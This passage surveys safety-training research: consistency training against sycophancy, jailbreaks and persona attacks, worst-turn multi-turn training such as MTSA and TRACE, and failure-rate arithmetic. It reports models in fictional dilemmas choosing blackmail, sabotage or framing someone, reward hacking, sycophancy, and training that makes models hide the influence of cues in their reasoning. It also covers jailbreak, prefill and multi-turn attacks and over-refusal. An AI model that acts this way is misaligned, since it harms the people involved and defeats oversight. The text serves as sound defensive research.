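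When Lin and colleagues used the warnings to defend three models against four automated attack methods, the average attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. Stopping 88.3% of the successful attacks would have cut the rate to about 8%. The gap may be because live attacks differ from the conversations used to measure the warnings. RECAST's training included only two of the four attack methods.

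### When users and adversaries change

All of these predictions depend on assumptions about the messages a model would receive. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when they don't. C3LLM's intervals apply to conversations generated from its networks, and real users don't follow those networks.

A small mismatch can undo a strong guarantee. Suppose a developer has shown that a model fails in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations of the tested kind, but a share s of real conversations is of some other kind. If nothing is known about the model's behaviour in those, the best available guarantee is

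failure rate ≤ (1 − s) × 0.0001 + s.

With s at 1%, the limit rises 100-fold, to about 1%. The real failure rate might be much lower, but the test can't show that. To keep a guarantee near 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to predict users' behavior almost that precisely.

The objection is much weaker when a test finds a high risk. An adversary can copy the tested conversations or choose others that work better, so DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72% is evidence of a weakness that people could exploit. An upper bound doesn't limit the risk from an adversary, who can avoid the conversations it covers. These methods are therefore better at showing that a model isn't ready for release than at showing that it is.

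Ordinary users are easier to predict than adversaries because they don't search for weaknesses. A developer can build a test from past conversations or from a trial with a limited number of users, as Jones and colleagues suggest. If a trial produced a million prompts, a forecast for 100 million would be within the range where they tested their method. But people may use a more capable model for new kinds of work, and an adversary has good reason to wait until after the trial.

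Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can see the highest ones rising before a failure occurs. These measurements would use the messages users actually send, rather than assumptions about what they will send. This would work best for failures that become gradually more likely across many prompts, and could easily miss an adversary who finds a reliable attack on the first day.

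## Can a model be trained to respond the same way however it is asked?

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant features of the prompt change. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request when asked directly but comply when the request is part of a story. Developers can use the refusal, which is the right response, to correct the model's response to the story.

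### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

The question "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4" is a clean prompt. Adding "I like answer A, but what do you think?" turns it into a wrapped prompt. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to give the same answer to the wrapped one, so nobody has to write the correct answer.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this method, known as BCT. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the wrapped prompt and y the original model's response to x, training reduces the loss

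loss_BCT = −log P(y | x′),

where P(y | x′) is the probability that the model being trained responds to x′ with y. The loss falls as that probability rises.

"Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought" tests its method, BCT, on GPT-3.5 Turbo with nine kinds of misleading cue. Training against one kind reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks, but reduced biased reasoning from the other kinds by only 37% on average. The lower figure matters more in practice, because a developer can't list every irrelevant thing that users might add to a prompt.

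### Matching the model's internal activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed making these numbers match instead of the responses. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), uses the loss

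loss_ACT = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h(x′) is the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt and h₀(x) is the original model's activations on the clean one. The double bars, squared, mean the sum of the squared differences. The two prompts have different lengths, so the researchers compared only the tokens at the end that both share. Training on all positions had made the model behave erratically.

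They first tested whether matching activations would help. When they replaced a small model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, it avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at only one layer raised the rate to just 65%. A deployed chatbot receives only the wrapped prompt, so it has no clean-prompt activations to copy. ACT therefore trains the model to produce similar activations on its own.

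### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. To test sycophancy, they used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They compared both methods with supervised training on an older model's answers and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the clean response more likely relative to the model's response to the wrapped prompt.

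| Training | Gemma 3 27B: avoided the wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B: MMLU accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoided the wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash: MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

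Both methods clearly helped Gemma. Gemini was already much less sycophantic, and its 0.7-point improvement under ACT is within the margin of error.

The researchers then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They trained only on pairs where the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

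| Training | Attack success rate, ClearHarm | Attack success rate, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

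BCT stopped nearly all of the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, a problem called over-refusal. Over-refusal would be less common in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that look harmful. They also left out the usual remedy of adding examples of such prompts, with helpful answers, to the training data.

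### Why fresh answers help

Irpan and colleagues point out that a fixed set of model answers can go out of date in two ways. The developer may change the rules about what a model should refuse, or the answers may come from a weaker model and make a stronger model trained on them less capable. BCT avoids both problems by generating its target answers with the model being trained, just before training starts.

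The sycophancy results are strong evidence that training on old answers can harm a model. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy by 24 points. The jailbreak results are mixed. The old answers in that experiment came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back, and the model trained on them answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than the BCT model did. Fresh answers seem to matter most when the old ones come from a far weaker model.

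### Personas, prefills and frustration

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the same idea to two other parts of the network. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Their losses are

loss_MLP = 1 − average cosine similarity of the MLP activations,

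loss_attention = average Jensen–Shannon divergence of the attention patterns.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Both losses therefore reach zero when the wrapped prompt produces the same internal pattern as the clean one. In sycophancy tests on new prompts, attention training cut the effect of the user's suggestion to 1.9% of its original size and MLP training cut it to 19%, averaged over five models.

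They also tested whether a list of harmless biographical facts could make a model take on the identity of the person described. Given 32 facts about a villain or dictator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the identity 93% of the time. BCT on 200 examples about Hitler reduced this to zero for all 44 personas tested, 43 of which were not in the training data. The test had only six responses per persona at that setting, or 264 in all, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 1%. None of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

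In another test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers over 20 turns, and a judge model scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of frustration. BCT cut the average score on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54, while all three methods based on internal activity raised it. BCT was also the only method that worked against prefills, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's response. A model reads from left to right, so words added after the prompt don't change its activity on the prompt, which left the other methods with no difference to correct.

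Training against one problem sometimes affected another. BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B, but BCT on frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT on jailbreaks left the jailbreak success rate almost unchanged, at 51%. Irpan and colleagues had cut the rate for the same model from 76.4% to 11.0% on prompts from the same collection, so the benefits of BCT appear to depend heavily on the details of training.

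### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT trains the model to copy a finished response. In use, however, a model continues its own text, and one unusual opening word can lead to a continuation unlike any in the responses it copied. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) train the model on its own attempts instead.

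They start with two copies of a model. The student receives the wrapped prompt x′ and writes a response. The teacher, which never changes, receives the clean prompt x and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token y_t of that response. The training signal is

δ_t = log P_student(y_t | x′, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens).

If the student begins with "Sure" with probability 50% and the teacher would do so with probability 1%, then δ is log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes "Sure" less likely. The student writes new responses at every step, so training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

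The researchers trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts for sycophancy and only 100 harmful requests for jailbreaks. Across three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT-style supervised training. Both methods stopped nearly all of 100 new jailbreaks.

A harder test used an attacker model trained against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on 97% of harmful requests without a defence and on at most 1% after on-policy training. For supervised training, the paper reports incompatible attack success rates of about 5% in the results section, 13% in the abstract and 87% in the introduction. The detailed results, about 12% and 4% on two Qwen models and near zero on a third model, fit the 5% figure. On-policy training still protects better than supervised training, but by much less than the introduction implies.

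On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. Supervised training on sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. Supervised training on jailbreaks reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy. Some of that drop could come from the training settings, because the supervised run used ten times the learning rate and made nine passes through the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one. But on-policy training is slower. Three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours, and six supervised runs took 2.5 hours.

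Han and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by giving the teacher extra information. In one example, only the teacher sees a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student learns to mention the danger unprompted when someone asks for a toddler's snack. This method beat supervised training on two of three models and matched it on the other.

### Matching rates instead of words

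Training a model to copy a whole response can teach it to hide what influenced it. Suppose a prompt includes someone's argument for a wrong answer. The clean response never mentions the argument, so BCT penalises the model for mentioning it, even if the argument still sways the answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT substantially reduced how often two models mentioned the cue when they switched to the answer it suggested. That makes it harder for anyone reading the model's reasoning to notice the cue's influence.

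Their alternative compares only how often a behaviour occurs. The model responds to each prompt many times, and a classifier sets T to 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. If p is the rate on the wrapped prompt and p_ref the rate on the clean one, each response to the wrapped prompt earns

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p).

If the model follows a bad suggestion 40% of the time but gives the same answer only 5% of the time without the suggestion, a response that follows it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The reward doesn't constrain the rest of the response, including whether it mentions the cue.

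Using 64 questions to BCT's 2,048, this method matched BCT on new kinds of cue for one model and beat it for the other. But each question needed 128 responses to each of two versions of the prompt, or 16,384 responses across all 64. The models mostly kept mentioning new cues, although one mentioned the cue used in training less often.

The test is noisy. Imran and colleagues took one response to each version of a question and counted how often the answer switched to the suggested option. The models got at most 18% of the questions right, so many answers must have been guesses. If a guess lands on the suggested option 20% of the time with or without the cue, 16% of guessed questions (0.8 × 0.2) will count as switches even though the cue had no effect.

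A rate is the natural target for occasional compliance, but a model trained with this method would learn little from rare failures. If a prompt produces one failure per 10,000 responses on average, a sample of 128 has about a 1.3% chance of containing any, and if no response to the wrapped prompt fails, every reward is zero. Chance can also make the formula reward failing, as when the clean prompt happens to produce two failures and the wrapped prompt one. The method allows the target to be the lowest rate among several reference prompts, which would make this less likely.

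### When the plain answer is already wrong

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They deliberately trained faults into open models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These are the average changes in the rate of misbehaviour after ACT and BCT, in percentage points, over 20 runs each:

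| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading clue | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 ACT runs and 7 of the 20 BCT runs, so the average increase under BCT could be due to chance. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training weakens faults that vary with the wording and strengthens those that don't. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms.

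They say their results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic at the start, so the responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no wrong answer to agree with.

The danger seems smaller for finished assistants. Across the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without assistant training and was essentially unchanged in versions with it. A separate result on refusals is more worrying. On a test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The models had unusual training histories, but a developer should still repeat the safety tests after consistency training.

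Irpan and colleagues avoided copying bad behaviour by discarding pairs where the model had complied with the clean request. This works, but the method then relies on human judgement about which responses are bad.

### Ignoring too much

A model can also learn to disregard information that should change its response. In the persona tests, BCT was as effective at stopping the model from taking on harmless identities, such as Einstein's, as it was with those of dictators. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result, so the model had apparently learned to ignore biographical context in general. This defends well against manipulation but hinders harmless uses, such as rehearsing an interview with Marie Curie. Attention training better preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless personas. The model still took on about half of the personas of both kinds, but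 its answers to ethical questions became much safer when the persona was harmful and stayed safe when it was harmless.

The choice of pairs determines what the model learns to ignore. A suggested answer to an arithmetic question is clearly irrelevant, but a fictional setting sometimes matters, since a novelist may need a threatening letter that nobody should write for real use. It is even harder to decide whether earlier messages in a conversation should matter, for the reasons given in the first section.

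### Asking the same question again

Making a model consistent across wordings doesn't make it consistent across attempts. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time when asked plainly and 40% of the time when the request is part of a story. Perfect consistency across wordings would bring the rate for the story version down to 2%. If attempts are independent, a user who sent either version 100 times would still have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

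The result also depends on which responses the model copies. After perfect training, the failure rate on the wrapped prompt would be:

| Responses used as targets | Clean prompt fails 2% of the time | Clean prompt fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses, all kept | 2% | 60% |
| Only the most likely response | 0% | 100% |
| Random responses, refusals only | 0% | 0% |

On-policy training and rate matching are both meant to reproduce the clean prompt's probabilities, as in the top row. Copying the most likely response removes rare failures but makes common ones permanent. Keeping only refusals, as Irpan and colleagues did, is the only option here that removes both. But even that training acts directly only on the wrapped prompt, and an adversary can go back to the clean one.

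Real training falls short of these ideals. If every attempt against the BCT version of Gemini had the same independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Most requests would probably take more attempts, because the model resists some requests much less than others. Most of these studies took only one or a few responses per prompt, and Han and colleagues measured sycophancy at temperature 0, so the results provide little evidence about repeated attempts.

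### Making consistency part of the goal

Pres and colleagues want developers to optimise consistency directly, alongside the usual goals of training. If L measures how well a model does on those goals and φ is their consistency score of 0 or −1, training would maximise

L + λ × (average φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They intend L to rule out useless solutions, such as refusing everything.

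The same formula can cover repeated attempts if the two prompts in a pair are identical. For a model that complies with probability p, two independent responses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average φ is −2p(1 − p). Maximising this alone pushes p towards 0 if it starts below one half and towards 1 if it starts above, which is the problem that Africa and Mani warn about. Now let L subtract a penalty c for each failure. The total is

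−c × p − 2λ × p(1 − p),

and its slope is −c − 2λ(1 − 2p). The slope is negative for every p as long as c is more than 2λ, so training then reduces any failure rate, however high. The penalty requires a judge that can recognise a failure, however, and much of the appeal of consistency training was that it could do without one.

Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, as training on some instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. The evidence so far is mixed. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, jailbreak training reduced sycophancy, but frustration training made jailbreaks easier. Pres and colleagues also want models to be consistent with their own descriptions of themselves, so that a model that predicts it would refuse a request does refuse it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) introduces a training method for this, which can change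 a model's behaviour to fit its explanation of that behaviour, the explanation to fit the behaviour, or both.

They accept that consistency may make a model too rigid for tasks where context matters, and regard how much as an open question. Their score can compare any number of responses, so it could in principle apply to every turn of a conversation, but the methods tested here mostly correct one response at a time.

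## Can training target the worst turn of a conversation?

Consistency training, like most other safety training, mostly corrects one response at a time. If a single bad reply can do serious harm, a developer would rather train against the worst reply in each conversation. This is difficult because rare failures seldom appear in training, and a failure at turn 15 may have started with a reply at turn 5.

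### Why training barely reacts to rare failures

In preference training, a model writes several responses, people or another model score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model fails once in 10,000 responses and each update uses 500 responses, about 95% of updates will contain no failures.

Even with unlimited samples, rewarding the average response gives little pressure against a rare failure. Suppose a single adjustable score s sets the failure rate, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the model earns 1 for a good response and 0 for a failure. The average reward is then 1 − p, and its slope is

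d(1 − p)/ds = −p(1 − p).

At a failure rate p of 50%, the slope has a magnitude of 0.25. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.0001, so each update moves the score only 1/2,500 as far. The same change in the score also changes p less when p is small, so p falls at a rate roughly proportional to p². If training takes 900 updates to get from 1% to 0.1%, it will take another 9,000 to reach 0.01%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models have billions of parameters and their training usually rescales the updates. However, rescaling can't help if an update contains no failures.

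Developers can get around the shortage by adding bad responses to the training data, as DPO does with its pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Conversation histories are harder to supply, because the model's input at turn 15 includes 14 earlier turns, partly written by the model itself, and no dataset covers more than a tiny part of what those turns could contain. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MTSA* that many methods for multi-turn tasks train only on the last reply of each conversation, which leaves a mismatch between training and use.

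### Searching for failures on purpose

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, searched for rare failures so that it would have more of them to train on. Christiano proposed the project, and Ziegler and his colleagues described it in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, a classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors spent months labelling text and writing passages that fooled the classifier, and the researchers then trained it on those passages.

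This roughly doubled the average time a contractor needed to find a new mistake, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But Redwood had hoped for a system with no detectable failures, and in a retrospective later in 2022 the researchers wrote that they had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not made these any rarer. Passages that people invent to fool a classifier are probably quite different from the ones it gets wrong by chance. The project also judged each continuation separately, so it measured reliability per response rather than over a conversation.

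### Training on the worst few percent

Another approach is to reward the model for its worst turn in a conversation instead of its average turn. Suppose each reply in a 20-turn conversation scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. One bad reply lowers the average score from 1 to 0.95, but it lowers the worst-turn score from 1 to 0. Training on the worst-turn score therefore penalises an isolated lapse about 20 times as heavily. When scores are pass-or-fail, it also directly minimises the trajectory failure rate.

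A developer can go further and train only on the worst conversations. Conditional value at risk, described earlier as a metric, then becomes the objective:

maximise E[R | R ≤ q],

where R is the reward for a conversation and q is the cut-off for the worst share α of conversations. In practice, the developer samples N conversations, sorts them by reward and updates the model on the worst α × N.

Risk-averse objectives like this one need many samples because they discard most of them. With α at 1%, a batch of 1,000 conversations leaves only ten to learn from, and learning from 1,000 conversations would take a batch of 100,000.

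Sorting also can't find failures that didn't happen. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, the worst ten in a batch of 1,000 will usually be clumsy but harmless, and the update will make them less clumsy. By the rule of three, a batch would need about 30,000 conversations, or 600,000 replies at 20 turns each, to have a 95% chance of including a failure. Common failures cause a different problem if the score is pass or fail. When 5% of conversations fail, the worst 1% all score 0, so the selected conversations include no higher-scoring ones to learn from. A developer could start with a large α and shrink it as the model improves. It might also help to sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did to measure rare failures, and correct for the difference between the two.

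### Tracing a failure back to an earlier reply

A low score for a conversation doesn't identify the reply that needs to change. If one reply out of 20 is harmful, lowering the reward for all of them also discourages the 19 good ones. But penalizing only the harmful reply may miss the cause, for example if the model accepted a misleading premise at turn 2 and everything afterwards followed from it.

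MTSA judges a reply by how the conversation ends. At a given turn, it takes two alternative replies, r and r′, and continues the conversation from each of them. If the finished conversations earn rewards R and R′, training minimises

{(1/η) × [log(π_new(r) / π_old(r)) − log(π_new(r′) / π_old(r′))] − (R − R′)}²,

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, and η controls the size of the change. If r leads to a safe ending and r′ to a harmful one, training makes r more likely relative to r′, even if both looked harmless when the model wrote them.

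Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model alongside the defended one for three rounds, so that it kept producing failures to train on. The final attacker succeeded against the original Zephyr 7B model 74.5% of the time and against the trained version 23.5% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. The success rates of two other attack methods against Zephyr also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. These reductions are proportionally similar to Zephyr's reduction against the final attacker, so the model had learned to resist more than the attacker it trained with. The method used about 20% more tokens than training on the last reply alone.

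The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's text and main table are inconsistent. The text reports a 5.62% increase in wrongly refused prompts, but the table shows the score for these prompts falling from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr.

MTSA doesn't quite target the worst turn. Its reward balances the safety and helpfulness of the finished conversation, so a harmful reply at turn 3 might still earn a fair reward if the next two were excellent. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether one harmful reply counts as a successful attack, so it is unclear whether 23.5% is a trajectory failure rate. Training conversations had at most five turns. In longer tests, the attacker did best at turn 3 and got steadily weaker up to turn 8, so attacks by this attacker are a poor test of long conversations.

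### Why good single responses don't guarantee a good conversation

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trajectory fragility" for failures that appear over a conversation despite good training on single responses, and proves three claims about it.

A low training loss does not guarantee that a model will give few unsafe replies in a conversation. Two models can respond identically to every training prompt, and so have the same loss, but behave in opposite ways on every conversation history outside the training data. Over ten such turns, one might give ten unsafe replies and the other none.

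Small risks also add up. If the hazard never falls below some minimum, the growth formula from earlier gives a lower limit on the trajectory failure rate. With a minimum hazard of 2%, at least 18% of ten-turn conversations will fail.

The third claim is that a strong preference for the safe response can leave dangerous text almost untouched. DPO compares whole responses using the margin

log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)),

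where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and π_ref the original model. Suppose y⁻ is a set of harmful instructions that begins with "Sure". Training could make "Sure" 1,000 times less likely as an opening and change nothing else. The margin would rise by log 1,000, or about 6.9, but if a later conversation led the model past that opening, the rest of the instructions would be as likely as before.

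Li and colleagues note that the claims apply to any method that learns from a limited set of examples, including their own. The proof therefore explains why single-response training can fail, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer TRACE.

They also derive conditions under which single-turn training does protect conversations:

expected unsafe turns ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

B is the sum of the original model's chances of producing an unsafe token at each point in the new model's conversations. ρ is the share of that risk at points where training included a request with the same harmful intent. Δ measures how much training reduced the risk on those requests, ε measures how much the risk differs between a training request and the matching point in a conversation, and L measures any new risk elsewhere.

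Suppose training covered 80% of the risk and reduced it 20-fold (Δ = 3), with a mismatch of ε = 0.5. The limit is then 31% of B, plus L. With ε = 1.5, the reduction disappears. With no mismatch and perfect suppression, 20% of B would remain, because training did not cover it. The trajectory failure rate is at most the expected number of unsafe turns, by the union bound. But B describes the original model in conversations that the new model produced, so a low limit doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the original model was in the original's own conversations.

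### How TRACE assigns credit

TRACE ("Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure") trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one. Despite its name, it divides credit among the tokens within a response, not among the turns of a conversation.

For the safe response, it compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the internal direction associated with refusing. Each token y_j gets the score

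r_j = log π_ref(y_j) − log π_abl(y_j),

where π_abl is the probability under the altered copy. A token has a high score if the model's tendency to refuse made it more likely. TRACE then adds a discounted share of the scores that follow:

G_j = r_j + λ × G_(j+1).

Suppose the tokens in "I cannot help" score 0.2, 3 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. Working backwards, "help" keeps its 0.4, "cannot" rises to 3.2 and "I" rises to 1.8. The word "I" had the lowest original score, but its new score is higher because it leads to "cannot". Training gives more weight to tokens above the response's median score and less to those below it.

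TRACE selects up to ten tokens from the rejected response, choosing those whose probability is highest relative to the original model. It trains against those tokens and the model's most likely alternatives at the same positions, because penalising only "Sure" might lead the model to use "Certainly" instead. A penalty on large gradients limits damage to the model's other abilities.

### What TRACE achieved

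Li and colleagues tested five open models against seven kinds of multi-turn attack and counted an attack as successful if any turn was harmful. These results are therefore trajectory failure rates. The baselines were seven other training methods, including DPO, that used the same 400 pairs. The table gives the average over the seven attacks:

| Model | Before training | Best baseline | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
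| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. (The starting figure for Qwen 3.5 27B is unclear because the paper prints the same seven results for it as for Llama 3.1 8B, which must be a mistake.) Every baseline left Qwen 3.6 27B easier to attack over several turns than before training, so safety training on single responses can evidently make conversations less safe.

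TRACE raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 5.5% to 17.2%. Changing one setting of the gradient penalty lowered this to 12.2% but raised the attack success rate from 27.1% to 31.3%, which looks like a better compromise for a general assistant. TRACE is unlikely to work merely by making the model refuse more, because the baseline W-DOOR refused almost as many harmless prompts as this adjusted version (11.8%), yet attacks on it succeeded 59.3% of the time. Across the models, scores on two general tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, fell by at most 1.23 points. Without the gradient penalty, attacks on Llama succeeded only 20.9% of the time, but its HellaSwag score fell by a further 2.9 points.

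The method seems sensitive to its settings. On Llama, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time when λ was 0 and 40.3% when it was 0.9, compared with 27.1% at 0.5. Doubling the number of tokens selected in rejected responses from 10 to 20 raised the rate to 46.6%. The researchers explored settings on Llama, so its result may slightly overstate the method's benefit, but the other four models also improved with similar settings.

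These experiments provide good evidence that training can lower the trajectory failure rate, but little evidence about rare failures. A model that gives way in 29% of attacks still fails often, and X-Teaming, the hardest attack, succeeded 54% of the time on average. The tested models also used greedy decoding, so the results don't include harmful replies that appear only under random sampling. Lowering the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 may need quite different methods.

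### Does the training carry over to new situations?

TRACE's benefits carried over from single requests to conversations, but both involved familiar kinds of harmful request. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training would carry over to situations that looked quite different. They placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

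The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

A dataset with 28 times fewer tokens did equally well on the dilemmas and better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In these examples a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no chance to misbehave. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to better fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

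The results suggest that training a model on explanations of principles generalizes better than training it on repeated examples of correct actions. But the rates are averages over test scenarios, and the study did not measure the worst turns in long conversations, so it does not show that this training removes occasional compliance.

Earlier training also affects how later training carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents.

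Improving a particular benchmark is easier. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for all ten categories of failure it tackled. The fixes improved the target benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities, but they may not work elsewhere.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is fairly pessimistic about this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of priorities, not the result of one experiment, but it concerns more recent models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues mainly used. The two accounts are compatible, because some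 training data in the earlier study carried over much better than other data, and even the most successful data came with no guarantee about untested situations.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like those in the test can hide a problem without removing it. Worst-turn training has the same weakness, because a developer who trains and tests against the same attacker will get a reassuring score that may not hold for other attackers. Developers therefore need to keep some attacks and some kinds of long conversation out of training so that tests using them can still reveal failures.

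## How consistent does a model need to be?

Before releasing a model, a company needs to estimate how many failures will occur and how much harm each could do. A failure rate that hardly matters for a writing assistant could be unacceptable for an agent that moves money.

### One failure in a million

A model that fails once in a million responses and gives a billion responses a day will fail about 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. ChatGPT would reach a billion responses a day if its users averaged one each. An OpenAI executive, Adam Fry, put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Most users would never notice a failure, because someone who gets ten responses a day has only about a 0.4% chance of seeing one in a year.

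If each failure wastes one minute, users worldwide lose a total of about 17 hours a day. Suppose instead that each failure gives someone dangerous instructions, and that one in a million of these leads to a deadly attack. The expected number of attacks is then 0.365 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require a failure rate about 365 times lower. A company can refund a wrong charge or restore a deleted file, and use early mistakes to prevent later ones, but it can't rely on this approach when even one case of the harm would be intolerable.

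A failure rate of one in a million also means little unless we know what the model was asked to do. If one message in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, a million messages include 100 dangerous requests, so a model that fails once in a million responses complies with 1% of them.

### The same rate in three situations

Suppose a model fails in one response or action out of 1,000, independently each time.

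| Situation | Number of chances | Chance of at least one failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user asks questions | 10 | 1.0% | The user can often ask again |
| An adversary repeats a forbidden request | 1,000 | 63% | The adversary keeps the answer |
| An agent carries out a task | 100 | 9.5% | The action may be permanent |

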